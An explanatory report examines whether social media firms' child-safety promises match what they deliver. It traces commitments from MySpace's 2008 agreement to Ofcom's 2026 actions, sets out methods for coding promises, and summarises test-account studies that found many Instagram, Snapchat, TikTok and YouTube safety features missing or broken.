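# Do Technology Firms' Child-Safety Promises Predict What Happens? How to Measure It, and What the Record Shows

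## What technology firms have promised about child safety

A child-safety commitment is a technology firm's public statement that it does, or will do, something to protect children without a legal order to do so. The protection is the feature, rule or practice that the firm describes, such as private profiles for teenagers or a block on messages from adult strangers. Social media firms and game companies have made such commitments for nearly two decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to make them too. Parents rely on these commitments when deciding what a child may use, and lawmakers consider them when deciding whether to legislate.

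MySpace, then a popular social network, made an early child-safety promise on 14 January 2008, in an agreement with the attorneys general (the chief legal officers) of 49 US states and the District of Columbia. According to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Announces Nationwide Agreement with MySpace* (2008), the company agreed to create a task force on technology for verifying users' age and identity. Digital Trends' *MySpace, 49 States Reach Online Safety Pact* reported that MySpace would make the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default and set up a registry through which parents could stop their children from opening a profile. Much of the later history also concerns how to tell which users are children and which settings their accounts should start with.

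- January 2008: MySpace reaches its agreement with the attorneys general.
- 2009: Google and other firms sign the European Union's Safer Social Networking Principles.
- 2015: YouTube launches YouTube Kids, a separate app for younger children, according to Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*.
- 2019: The US Federal Trade Commission fines YouTube and Musical.ly (now TikTok) under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which bars firms from collecting personal data from under-13s without a parent's consent, as Ma and colleagues also recount.
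- 2022: Snapchat and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, each open a "Family Center" for parents.
- April 2024: Ten firms sign a pledge to keep generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM).
- July 2025: UK duties to protect children from harmful content come into force, with the regulator Ofcom as enforcer.
- March 2026: A New Mexico jury finds that Meta made false or misleading statements about safety.
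- May 2026: Snap, Meta and Roblox promise Ofcom new protections against grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child.
- June 2026: The UK government announces restrictions on social media for under-16s, as Ofcom (2026) noted.
- August 2026: A New Mexico judge orders changes to Facebook and Instagram, and Meta agrees to a proposed settlement with 51 attorneys general.
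- November 2026: Ofcom tightens its rules on CSAM, in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

### Five forms of promise

Some commitments are pledges, which several firms (the signatories) adopt together. The signatories of the 2024 pledge also agreed to publish their progress, according to Thorn (2024), a child-protection organisation that helped to write the pledge. Pledges appeal partly because they can be adopted faster than laws. When Google signed the 2009 principles, Luc Delany, one of its policy staff, argued that legislation takes time and may be out of date before anyone can enforce it. But the same wording has to suit very different businesses, which leaves little room for particular settings or dates.

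Firms also announce products of their own, such as the 2022 Family Center tools, which gave parents a dashboard for following a teenager's activity and adjusting settings. Ma and colleagues read 352 press releases and safety posts that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. Most dealt with harmful content or contact between users, and fewer with who gets onto the platform. The researchers found mismatches between the features firms announced and those users could get, unclear or inconsistent explanations of how features work, and a lack of evidence that they reduce risk. They excluded regulatory filings, so their findings cover only what firms tell the public, which may be less than what the firms know.

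Published policies are standing rules, usually in a service's terms of use. The best known is the minimum age of 13. In a survey from late 2025, Ofcom (2026) found that 84% of UK children aged 8 to 12 had used at least one of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat within a month. That number somewhat overstates the rule-breaking, because YouTube allows under-13s to use parent-supervised accounts and the survey could not separate these. The figure for TikTok alone was 45%.

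The fourth kind of promise is a commitment to a regulator. In March 2026 Ofcom wrote to the firms behind six services with four demands, on grooming, content feeds, the testing of new products on children and minimum ages, and gave them seven weeks to answer. *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), Ofcom's report of 21 May, records their answers. Snap agreed to stop adult strangers from contacting children by default and to stop prompting children to add people they do not know, though only in the UK. Meta said it would hide teenagers' connection lists on Instagram by default and use AI to detect sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers. Roblox promised to let parents of under-16s switch off direct chat. TikTok and YouTube offered no significant changes and said their feeds were already safe for children.

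Promises like these are easier to follow up than a press release because they have a named recipient and often a deadline (Snap's was the end of the summer). But they can also remain private. In March, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, complained of a gap between what firms promised in private and what they did publicly. Of the firms that answered in May, only TikTok, which had promised almost nothing new, published a version of its response itself.

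Finally, firms make claims in testimony and advertising. PBS News reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record on child safety when he testified in federal court in Oakland, California, on 25 August 2026. Opposing lawyers can question a witness on the details, but advertisements don't face that kind of questioning. Meta has promoted Instagram's Teen Accounts, its package of settings for teenagers, on television and in podcasts.

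### Promises, legal duties and court orders

A firm can drop a commitment if it changes its mind, but it must still meet its legal duties. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can punish firms that don't. On 4 September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, and a further £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information.

A firm can have a legal duty and make a voluntary promise on the same subject. UK law requires firms to assess the risks of significant changes before launching them, and in October 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had done this adequately for a feature called Instagram Instants. The Act does not require firms to tell Ofcom about every such assessment, but the owners of five of the six services promised in May to do so. TikTok said it would tell Ofcom where required.

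Court-ordered terms bind only the firm that was sued. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to limit under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month on its platforms, among other measures. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, noted that nobody yet knows how well these measures would protect children. Meta said it was confident in its record and would appeal. Meta must also keep under-18s' Instagram accounts private by default, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. The order lets a judge enforce a setting that MySpace offered voluntarily in 2008. It runs for five years and requires Meta to file public compliance reports twice a year, as the New Mexico Department of Justice's *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta* explains.

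The settlement that Meta reached with the states later that month works similarly, though it needed a judge's approval to take effect. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), its terms include a two-hour daily limit for under-18s that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor who may take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

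Voluntary statements also carry legal risk. Consumer-protection law in many places forbids businesses to mislead their customers, and this can cover safety claims. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers false advertising and misleading statements about goods, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations by Meta and set a penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. No law had required Meta to describe its platforms as safe, but once it did, a jury could judge whether the description was true. Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

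### Who does the checking

Regulators such as Ofcom and the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and issue fines. US state attorneys general can sue, and they were among the first to test a service by posing as children. In 2007 New York investigators set up Facebook profiles as 12- to 14-year-olds, and users looking for sex quickly contacted them, according to WRAL's *MySpace Agrees to New Safety Measures*. Researchers now call such profiles test accounts and use them to see what a child, a parent or an ill-intentioned adult would encounter on a service.

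Academics and campaign groups mostly work without access to firms' records, and they often work together. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and the London School of Economics examined 70 platforms and concluded that the large established firms had pulled back from built-in protections.

None of these checkers is completely neutral. Attorneys general want to win their lawsuits, and campaign groups generally want stricter rules. Ofcom credited its own "sustained public and private pressure" for the promises of May 2026. The firms have the opposite interest, and they hold most of the data.

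### From promise to result

Between a promise and a safer child lie five links.

1. The firm builds the protection.
2. The protection works as the firm described it.
3. It reaches children, which usually means that the service has to know who is a child.
4. Children or their parents use it.
5. Harm to children falls.

The owner of Lantern, an invented video app, promises a night lock that closes the app to under-16s from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The lock works as announced. But of every 100 under-16s on Lantern, 40 signed up with an adult's birth date, so the lock is available to only 60. It is also opt-in, so a child or parent has to find it and turn it on, and only six do. Three of those six then spend the night on a rival app. The owner can truthfully say that Lantern has a working night lock for under-16s, but the lock keeps only three of every 100 off such apps overnight. If the lock had been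 on by default, it would have started out active for all 60, though it could still have been turned off.

Real disputes concern the same links. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that in the Oakland trial the states accused Mosseri of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close Instagram, when very few of them used it. Meta denied the states' allegations. The accusation concerns the fourth link and did not require proof that the feature was missing or faulty. Ofcom is more worried about the third link. Snap's new grooming protections help only those children whom Snapchat recognises as children, and in *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) Ofcom expressed serious doubts about the methods that some popular services use to infer a user's age.

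The last link is the hardest to observe. About seven in ten UK children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in spring 2025. The share was much the same (73% over four weeks) that November and December, after the new legal duties had come into force. Even when such a figure changes, it is difficult to tell which protection caused the change. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that design features cause harm in combination, so testing one feature at a time will find weaker effects.

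### What it means for a promise to predict something

A promise predicts a protection if the protection is more common, or works better, at firms that have promised it than at firms that have not. The promise does not have to cause the protection. Roblox, for example, restricted chat between adults and children before it answered Ofcom. An accurate statement about an existing protection is still useful to parents.

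A list of broken promises, however long and accurate, cannot show whether promises predict what firms do, because it leaves out the firms that promised nothing. Suppose ten firms promise private profiles for teenagers and six deliver them. If only 10% of the firms that made no promise have private profiles, a parent who hears the promise should raise the odds from 10% to 60%, so the promise was informative despite the four failures. If 60% of those firms have them, the promise added no information. If 80% do, the promise was a mild warning sign.

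Such lists are also unrepresentative. Reporters and lawyers have little reason to write about promises that firms kept, and firms that never make promises cannot appear.

In May 2026, Snap, Meta and Roblox made new promises to Ofcom, while TikTok and YouTube mostly did not. *Tech giants promise British regulator they will tweak platforms*, in The Record, reports that YouTube welcomed other firms' commitments to adopt features "similar to those we already have available". If YouTube is right, it already had better protection than the firms making new promises. Ofcom disagreed and cited its research. Among secondary-school children who had seen harmful content, 53% recalled seeing it on TikTok, 36% on YouTube, 34% on Instagram and 31% on Facebook. Instagram and Facebook, whose owner Meta made new promises, have the lowest shares of the four. But Ofcom published these figures on the same day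 as the promises, before the firms had carried them out, and YouTube reaches more children than the other three services, which alone would raise its share.

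## Turning public promises into claims that can be tested

To measure how often a firm keeps its promises, a researcher must first decide what counts as one promise. One news post may contain twenty, and three posts in three years may all describe the same setting. The work has four steps: choosing firms and dates, collecting the firms' statements, splitting the statements into single claims, and coding each claim. Someone who already knows which promises failed can bias the result at any step, often without meaning to, so it is best to write the rules before checking what the firms did.

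### Choosing firms and collecting statements

Researchers should choose firms by a rule unrelated to how the firms behaved. Ma and colleagues chose the four platforms most popular with young people in the US and started from 2019, the year of the Federal Trade Commission's fines. Starting from notorious cases, such as Take a Break, the Instagram reminder at issue in the Oakland trial, would produce another unrepresentative list of broken promises.

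Ma and colleagues collected 1,952 press releases and 376 posts from the firms' help and safety pages. Many help pages carried no date, so the researchers used the earliest copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. They kept the 271 documents that mentioned young people, online safety and a technical feature, then added 81 more by following the links in these. YouTube accounted for 65 of the added documents and Meta for none, which raised YouTube's share of the collection from 25% to 38%. The number of documents is therefore a poor measure of how much a firm promised. The collection also misses any promise made only in advertising, podcasts or text inside the apps.

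### Splitting and coding

A single claim covers one protection and one group of children, and can be true or false on its own. Each claim gets seven codes.

| Code | How to decide |
|---|---|
| Specific or vague | Specific if two readers would agree on what observation would prove the claim false |
| Default-on or opt-in | Default-on if the protection starts out active on a child's account; a setting that the app only suggests is opt-in |
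| Dated or undated | Dated if the wording gives a time or describes something already in force; "soon" is undated |
| Visible from outside or not | Visible if someone without the firm's records could observe it, for example with a test account |
| Checked by an outsider or not | Checked if the firm names an independent body that will examine the claim and report on it |
| Penalty or none | Penalty if a contract, settlement or order lets somebody punish the firm for breaking this promise |
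| Action or result | Action if it describes what the firm or its product does; result if it describes what happens to children |

Neighbouring sentences in one post often need different codes. Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) describes AI replies suited to teenagers (default-on) and a planned switch that would let parents turn off one-to-one chats with AI characters (opt-in).

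The penalty code ignores general consumer-protection law, which would put nearly every specific claim in the same box.

Usage figures fit neither the "action" nor the "result" category. In 2025 Instagram announced that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 had stayed within its built-in restrictions. Teenagers of this age need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so the figure partly measures how well that requirement keeps them from doing so. It does not measure whether teenagers are safer within the restrictions.

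### What four firms wrote about

Ma and colleagues wanted to know what the firms talked about, so they used a different scheme. Two coders copied out every passage that described a safety feature and sorted the features into 30 types, which the researchers grouped into seven "problem areas". The counts below are calculated from the percentages in their paper.

| Problem area | Mentions | Share | Most-mentioned type of feature |
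|---|---|---|---|
| Content exposure (what children see) | 138 | 30.7% | Content levels by age or topic |
| Interpersonal communication | 123 | 27.3% | Message restrictions |
| Platform usage patterns (time and habits) | 56 | 12.4% | Time limits and reminders |
| Data access (who sees a child's data) | 54 | 12.0% | Privacy controls |
| Monetization (spending, earning, ads) | 38 | 8.4% | Ad settings |
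| Content creation | 27 | 6.0% | Limits on reusing a child's posts |
| Platform access (who gets in) | 14 | 3.1% | Age verification |

Another 68 mentions concerned parental supervision, which the researchers treated as applying to all seven areas. The paper also puts interpersonal communication at 23.8% because that figure includes the supervision mentions in the total, making it 123 out of 518 rather than 123 out of 450.

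Platform access has the lowest count, although nearly every other protection depends on it. But the counts measure publicity, so a firm that splits its news into many small posts will score higher than one that puts the same news in a single long post.

The paper also gives examples of the three communication faults. One concerns availability. During 2024, Meta used words such as "testing", "rolling out" and "planning" for a feature that blurs nude images in messages. It described the feature as "rolling out globally", but elsewhere warned that it might not be available in the reader's location.

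Firms were also unclear about how features operate. TikTok said in 2021 that accounts were private by default for ages 13 to 15. By 2025 it gave the range as everyone under 18 without mentioning the change, which favoured children. Snapchat required parents to be over 25 to use its Family Center and gave no reason.

The last fault is a lack of evidence that the promised measure had an effect. YouTube announced in 2019 that new software would remove "2X more" predatory comments, but it gave no baseline, so outsiders could not tell how many more comments that meant.

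Ma and colleagues quoted examples of these faults but did not count them, so their study cannot show how common each fault is or which firm is worst. They looked only for problems and did not test whether any feature worked. Two of the six researchers disclosed that they are expert witnesses for plaintiffs suing some of these platforms, and the team takes no money from the industry. But the quotations are easy to verify, and the faults are good reasons to code dates, defaults and results separately.

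### Instagram Teen Accounts, claim by claim

Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024), as originally published on 17 September, contains 22 claims related to safety, though a stricter reader could count a few more.

| Claim | Wording | Default | Date | Visible from outside | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts are private for under-16s, and for 16- and 17-year-olds who newly sign up | Specific | On | Dated | Yes | Action |
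| Only people whom teenagers follow or are connected to can message them | Specific | On | Dated | Yes | Action |
| Only people they follow can tag or mention them | Specific | On | Dated | Yes | Action |
| They start on the strictest sensitive-content setting | Specific | On | Dated | Yes | Action |
| A filter removes offensive words from comments and message requests | Vague | On | Dated | Yes | Action |
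| A reminder tells them to leave after 60 minutes a day | Specific | On | Dated | Yes | Action |
| Sleep mode mutes notifications and sends automatic replies from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Specific | On | Dated | Yes | Action |
| Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen settings | Specific | On | Dated | Yes | Action |
| Teenagers who try to use a new account with an adult birthday must verify their age | Specific | On | Dated | Yes | Action |
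| Supervising parents can see recent message contacts, cap daily time, block chosen hours and see chosen topics (four claims) | Specific | Opt-in | Dated | Yes | Action |
| Parents can make settings stricter themselves "soon" | Specific | Opt-in | Undated | Yes | Action |
| Technology will find teenagers who gave adult birthdays, with US tests early in 2025 | Vague | On | Dated | No | Action |
| Teenagers in the US, UK, Canada and Australia will be in Teen Accounts within 60 days | Specific | – | Dated | No | Action |
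| Rollout will start in the EU in 2024, worldwide in January and on other Meta platforms in 2025 (three claims) | Specific | – | Dated | Yes | Action |
| Teenagers are "even less likely" to be recommended sensitive content | Vague | – | Undated | No | Result |
| Teenagers have safe experiences, and their time is well spent (two claims) | Vague | – | Undated | No | Result |

The table omits two codes because they are the same for all 22 claims. Meta named nobody who would check the claims and attached no penalty to any of them. It printed praise from four outsiders, including the president of the National PTA, a US parents' and teachers' association, but none of them mentioned having tested anything.

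All 17 specific claims describe actions, and all three claims about results are vague. Meta could therefore keep every promise that is precise enough to test and still leave parents unsure whether their children were safer. Some of the vague wording, such as "peace of mind", is closer to what courts treat as sales talk than to a factual claim.

Splitting the text also reveals limits that are easy to miss. Meta wrote that it would automatically place teenagers in Teen Accounts, but the private default did not apply to 16- and 17-year-olds who already had public accounts. They could also loosen their own settings unless a parent was supervising them. Under the heading "See topics your teen is looking at", Meta offered to show parents only the topics the teenager had picked from a list. A coder should code the narrower wording and record the broader wording beside it, because parents may well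 have read only the heading.

### Promises that change after publication

The age check for new accounts with adult birthdays lasted about six months. On 27 March 2025 Meta added a note to the announcement saying that the measure had not worked as well as hoped and had locked out some parents who shared devices with their children. Meta was removing it and testing another approach, which would put suspected teenagers into the protected settings whatever birthday they had given. The note is fairly candid, but a second copy of the announcement, on Instagram's own site, doesn't include it. Instagram (2024) instead replaced the sentence about the check with a statement that it was "putting measures in place", under the date 28 March 2025. Anyone who collected only that page, and only once, after the edit, would not know that the promise had existed, so collectors need dated copies of every version.

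The two copies also differ on Europe. In the newsroom version, Meta planned "to start placing" EU teenagers in Teen Accounts in 2024, while on Instagram's site it planned to place them there in 2024. Meta's *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents* dates the start of the EU rollout to December 2024. Meta therefore kept the promise in the newsroom version but may have broken the one on Instagram's site.

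Later versions also include promises that Meta says it kept. It began bringing Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025, as promised, and by June they covered every country where Instagram operates.

The wording of a promise can become less specific over time. In October 2025 Meta promised to limit teenagers to content suitable for a PG-13 film, a US rating that an outside body defines. It applied the same standard to AI chats, Ortutay reported for the Associated Press in *Instagram says it will limit teens to PG-13 content by default*. A later Instagram help page has the heading "Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings", which names no particular rating and would be harder to prove false.

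A promise's penalty code can change even when its wording stays the same. In 2024, Meta would have faced no specific penalty if it had stopped making accounts private by default. In its 2026 agreement with the attorneys general, Meta committed to keeping that default. Once such terms take effect, keeping the default is evidence about enforcement rather than about voluntary promises, so each penalty code needs a date.

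### Counting announcements as features

Meta has often cited the number of its safety tools. In January 2023, Antigone Davis, its head of safety, counted "more than 30 tools" in *How Meta Is Working to Provide Safe, Age-Appropriate Experiences for Teens* (2023). A year later, the figure in Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024) was still "more than 30 tools and resources", although Meta's timeline has a dozen entries for 2023. By April 2024, it was "more than 50 tools, resources and features" in Meta's *Supporting Parents Online With Our Screen Smart Program* (2024), but the timeline has only nine entries for January to April of that year. Either the earlier figures were well short of the true count or Meta had widened what it was counting.

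Such lists make a poor sample. In 2025 Meta's page had 53 entries about Instagram. Researchers tried to test them for Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, an investigation by campaign groups, the research centre Cybersecurity for Democracy and the Meta whistleblower Arturo Béjar, and found that the page was "a list of press releases, not a list of currently active tools". It included several tools that no longer existed, without marking them. One was Take a Break, which *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (Mosseri, 2021) had announced for six countries.

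The researchers left out six entries, two because testing them would have meant uploading harmful content and four because they were mainly about privacy or choosing content. That left 47, of which 30 received the worst rating. But some of these entries overlap. The limit on adults messaging teenagers appears as a launch in March 2021 and again as a stricter default in January 2024, and the researchers recorded the same loophole against both. The launch of Teen Accounts and its arrival in the EU are separate entries, though the researchers noted that the second added no new feature. Repetition can also make a firm look better. Meta, for example, has separate entries for turning off comments, deleting them in bulk, pinning them and hiding them.

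Meta rejected the investigation. A spokesperson said it misstated how the tools work, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*, and Davis told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that Meta disagreed with the methodology. Meta called the investigation "misleading and dangerously speculative" in a statement published by the Norwegian child-safety site Barnevakten in *Respons fra Meta om sikkerhetsrapport*. The spokesperson also made three claims about results, without giving figures: teenagers in the protected accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

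By March 2026 Meta had retitled the page a "timeline" and explained that it had improved some items or merged them with others. The page then had 80 entries across all Meta's apps. They still included Take a Break, along with a partnership with schools, tests of unfinished features and the unreleased parental switch for AI characters. What counts as one entry is arbitrary. An older Instagram list, *Teen Safety & Well-Being Milestones*, has a separate milestone for a tool that blocks all of one person's accounts, while Meta's timeline mentions the tool only in a follow-up remark under May 2020.

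The remedy is to group announcements by the protection they describe, count each protection once, and record its dates as a history. This also allows a fairer assessment when a company replaces one tool with another. For example, Take a Break was opt-in, while the 60-minute reminder in Teen Accounts is on by default, so Meta arguably strengthened the protection even though it dropped a tool.

### When two coders disagree

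At least two people should code the same claims independently, then compare their results. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. When Ma and colleagues' coders judged whether press releases mentioned a technical feature, they agreed 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.689 because chance would have produced about 61% agreement. Kappa was 0.9 or higher on the other criteria. These figures measure agreement only on which documents to include. For the three faults, one coder drafted the codes and discussed them with the other, so there is no kappa for that coding.

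Rare codes need particular care because two coders can agree on most claims without sharing an idea of what the code means. Suppose each marks five of 100 claims as carrying a penalty, but they mark no claim in common. They agree on the 90 claims that neither marked, yet kappa is slightly below zero, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

When coders disagree, the cause is often a badly written rule. In the Fairplay investigation, researchers coded Instagram's warnings about hurtful comments as "user activated" and its nearly identical warnings about hurtful captions as "default on", although Meta described both as prompts that the app shows automatically. Vague dates also cause disagreement. Meta promised to start testing its technology for finding teenagers whose accounts list adult birthdays "early next year", and its timeline puts the start in April 2025.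 Coders will differ on whether April counts as early. That promise and the EU rollout can each be read in two ways, so Meta's score on the 2024 announcement can shift by two claims out of 22 even if coders agree on the facts. A careful study would publish the score under both readings.

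## Using test accounts to check promised protections

Once researchers have turned a promise into a list of specific claims, they can open accounts on the service to check which are true. Test accounts are suited to checking whether the firm built the protection and whether it works as described, the first two links between a promise and a safer child. They also give some idea of whether a child could find it. Researchers need other evidence to learn how many children use a protection or how often children come to harm.

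The method comes from computer security, where "red teams" attack a system to find its weak points. Researchers used a version of it in EU tests of social networks between 2009 and 2011. Undercover shoppers have used a similar approach to check sales of age-rated games, and testers now try it on chatbots. Two recent studies applied it to long lists of promised protections. Arturo Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy tested Instagram in 2025. *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, published in June 2026 by a team from New York University and Northeastern University, tested Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern, worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

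### Accounts, scenarios and grades

The 2025 study published by Fairplay and its partners used three kinds of account. The teenager's account started with all default settings. A second account represented a supervising parent. The rest represented adults and other teenagers with bad intentions, and the teenager's account followed some of them.

For each feature, the researchers wrote a scenario specifying when the feature should act, which accounts the test needed, and what should happen. They considered a teenager using the app normally, a teenager trying to get around a restriction, and an outsider trying to reach the teenager.

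Instagram announced in March 2021 that adults could no longer start private chats with teenagers who did not follow them. Researchers could test that promise as follows.

1. Create a teenager's account with default settings, and an adult's account that the teenager does not follow.
2. From the adult's account, try to start a chat through every part of the app that allows messages.
3. From the teenager's account, write to the adult first. Note whether the adult can answer and whether the teenager sees a warning.
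4. Record the screen, the date and the version of the app.
5. Repeat the test two weeks later.

When Béjar tested this promise in March 2025, four years after the announcement, adults still had one way to start the chats it was supposed to prevent. Instagram had fixed this by April, and the second round of tests in June and July confirmed the fix. The chats that the researchers had already started this way remained, and Instagram did not warn the teenager.

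The two-week wait matters most for content, because recommendations depend on what an account has already watched. In the second round, new accounts at first received some sensitive material in the home feed. After two weeks, they received harmful material in several parts of the app. But during those weeks the testers had also used the accounts to try Instagram's search protections, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from those searches. A better design would use one account for searching and another only for scrolling.

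The last step is grading. Researchers should fix the rubric before the first test, because "works" can mean several things and it is tempting to settle on a meaning after seeing the results. The 2025 study used three grades:

- **Red:** the feature was gone, or a user could get around it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort.
- **Yellow:** the feature worked as described but had a serious limitation. It might reduce harm rather than prevent it, do nothing for the wider community, or be opt-in.
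- **Green:** the feature worked, prevented harm, helped the wider community and was default-on.

### Instagram in 2025

Of the 47 entries they tested from Meta's list, the researchers rated 30 red, nine yellow and eight green.

| Type of risk | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent and compulsive use | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
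| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Content protections did worst. With the strictest setting on, the test accounts still received sexual, violent and self-harm material. Search protections caught only a narrow range of searches, and Instagram's search suggestions sometimes led to material that the protections should have hidden. Pressing "not interested" had little or no lasting effect.

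Results in the other categories were more mixed. Filters for offensive messages let severe abuse through, but blocking a person and turning off comments both worked. Instagram muted notifications overnight as promised, but its late-night reminders to close the app never appeared.

The hit rate is the share of promised protections that a check finds present and working. Here it includes features rated yellow as well as green, because yellow features also worked. That makes it 17 of 47, or 36%, about twice the 17% that the researchers rated green. Overlaps in Meta's list affect both figures.

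The grading was also somewhat uneven. Of the seven time-related entries, two were rated green and five red. The researchers commented favourably on only two, an activity dashboard and the overnight Quiet Mode, so these must be the greens. But the dashboard is opt-in, which should have ruled out a green rating. The five reds must then include a tool for resetting recommendations, although the researchers wrote that they had not tested the reset itself. Their breakdown of all 30 reds accounts for only 29: nine features they could not trigger and 20 that were easy to get around. None of this changes the result much. Excluding the reset tool would lower the red share from 64% (30 of 47) to 63% (29 of 46).

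The study's notes also allow a comparison of default-on and opt-in features. The researchers labelled 18 entries default-on and 28 as requiring the user to activate or configure something, and left one unlabelled. They noted that the feature worked for nine of the 28 opt-in entries but only one of the 18 default-on entries. The opt-in label is doubtful for the warnings about hurtful comments. If that entry is counted as default-on instead, the figures become nine of 27 and one of 19.

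An announcement that a feature will be "on by default" is a reason to expect wide coverage, but it isn't evidence that the feature works. These results don't show that defaults make features fail, because the opt-in tools mostly had simpler tasks. Turning off comments takes one command, whereas many default-on features had to recognise a harmful video, an abusive message or a suspicious adult.

### Four platforms in 2026

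The second study covered 86 features and ran from December 2025 to June 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* The researchers counted a feature as a success only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it, as they explained in a summary on the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* page.

Only 35 features did. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* breaks down the other 51:

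- Nine were missing, meaning that the researchers could not trigger them even by following the firm's description.
- Thirty-four were broken: they failed in a way that defeated their purpose, or were trivially easy to get around. Twelve of these were also buried, which means too deep in the settings or too hard to configure for an average child.
- Eight worked but were buried.

Published figures for the individual platforms conflict. The graph on Northeastern's page shows 20 failures for Instagram and ten for YouTube, which brings the total for all platforms to 50, but the same page gives 51. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in Duffy's CNN report, *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, which fit the stated total.

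| Platform | Tested | Succeeded | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 10 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 10 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| All four | 86 | 35 | 51 | 59% |

These results are a poor ranking of how safe the platforms are. Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, pointed out that the researchers did not claim to show which is safest. Regrading a single Snapchat feature would change Snapchat's rate by nine percentage points, and a gap that lets strangers reach children counts the same as a missing reminder. The Instagram result also cannot be compared with the one from 2025 to measure progress, because the 2026 study left out parental controls and graded differently.

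Tools against bullying, which the researchers classed as "conduct", failed on all four platforms. On Instagram, for example, the promised prompt to reconsider did not appear when abusive comments were sent between two teenagers' accounts. Instagram told Duffy that the prompt is not meant to appear when the two users follow each other. Researchers could easily check this by repeating the test with accounts that don't follow each other. If Instagram is right, the feature works as designed but does nothing about bullying between classmates who follow each other.

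About one in three tools against compulsive use succeeded. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all remind teenagers to take a break, but teenagers can dismiss the reminder and carry on. Meta and YouTube replied that this is intended and that children cannot dismiss time limits set through parental controls.

Search protections were uneven. TikTok suggested further harmful searches after a teenager's account searched for material on eating disorders and self-harm. YouTube's search restrictions passed the test, but its redirection to sources of help failed because a child could click past it. YouTube said that teenagers who click past it still see only content rated safe for their age.

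The researchers also tested whether strangers could contact children. On Snapchat, an adult's account could find a child's account and message it, and the child could read the messages without any warning after accepting the friend request. The tests ended in June, before the deadline for Snap's promise to Ofcom about contact from strangers, so the result is not evidence that Snap broke that promise.

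On Instagram, adults could not start a chat with a child who did not follow them, but if the child wrote first, the adult could reply without restriction. The researchers called the protection "compromised". Meta answered that a teenager who writes to an adult wants to connect, and that the feature works as intended. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* implied that an Instagram contact feature was failing, but had to withdraw the reference because the study itself acknowledged that the feature worked as intended.

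### How the criterion changes the result

The count of 51 failures depends on how a pass is defined. Eight of the failed features worked but were hard to find. Counting them as successes reduces the failures to 43 of 86 and raises the hit rate to exactly half.

The finding that nine features were missing is also open to argument. Meta told Duffy that the researchers may not have met the conditions that trigger them. For instance, the researchers saw no warning screens for sensitive content, but perhaps no such content appeared in their feeds. That is possible, and if so, the test could not show whether the feature was missing. The table shows the results if one accepts the firms' position on each point in turn.

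| Rule | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A feature must work and be realistic for a child to use | 51 of 86 | 59% |
| A feature must work, even if it is hard to find | 43 of 86 | 50% |
| The same, with missing features left out as untested | 34 of 77 | 44% |
| The same, with missing features counted as working | 34 of 86 | 40% |

In the last row, every doubt about missing features is resolved in the firms' favor, and two in five promised protections are still broken. The figure could be lower only if some of the features counted as broken were disputed.

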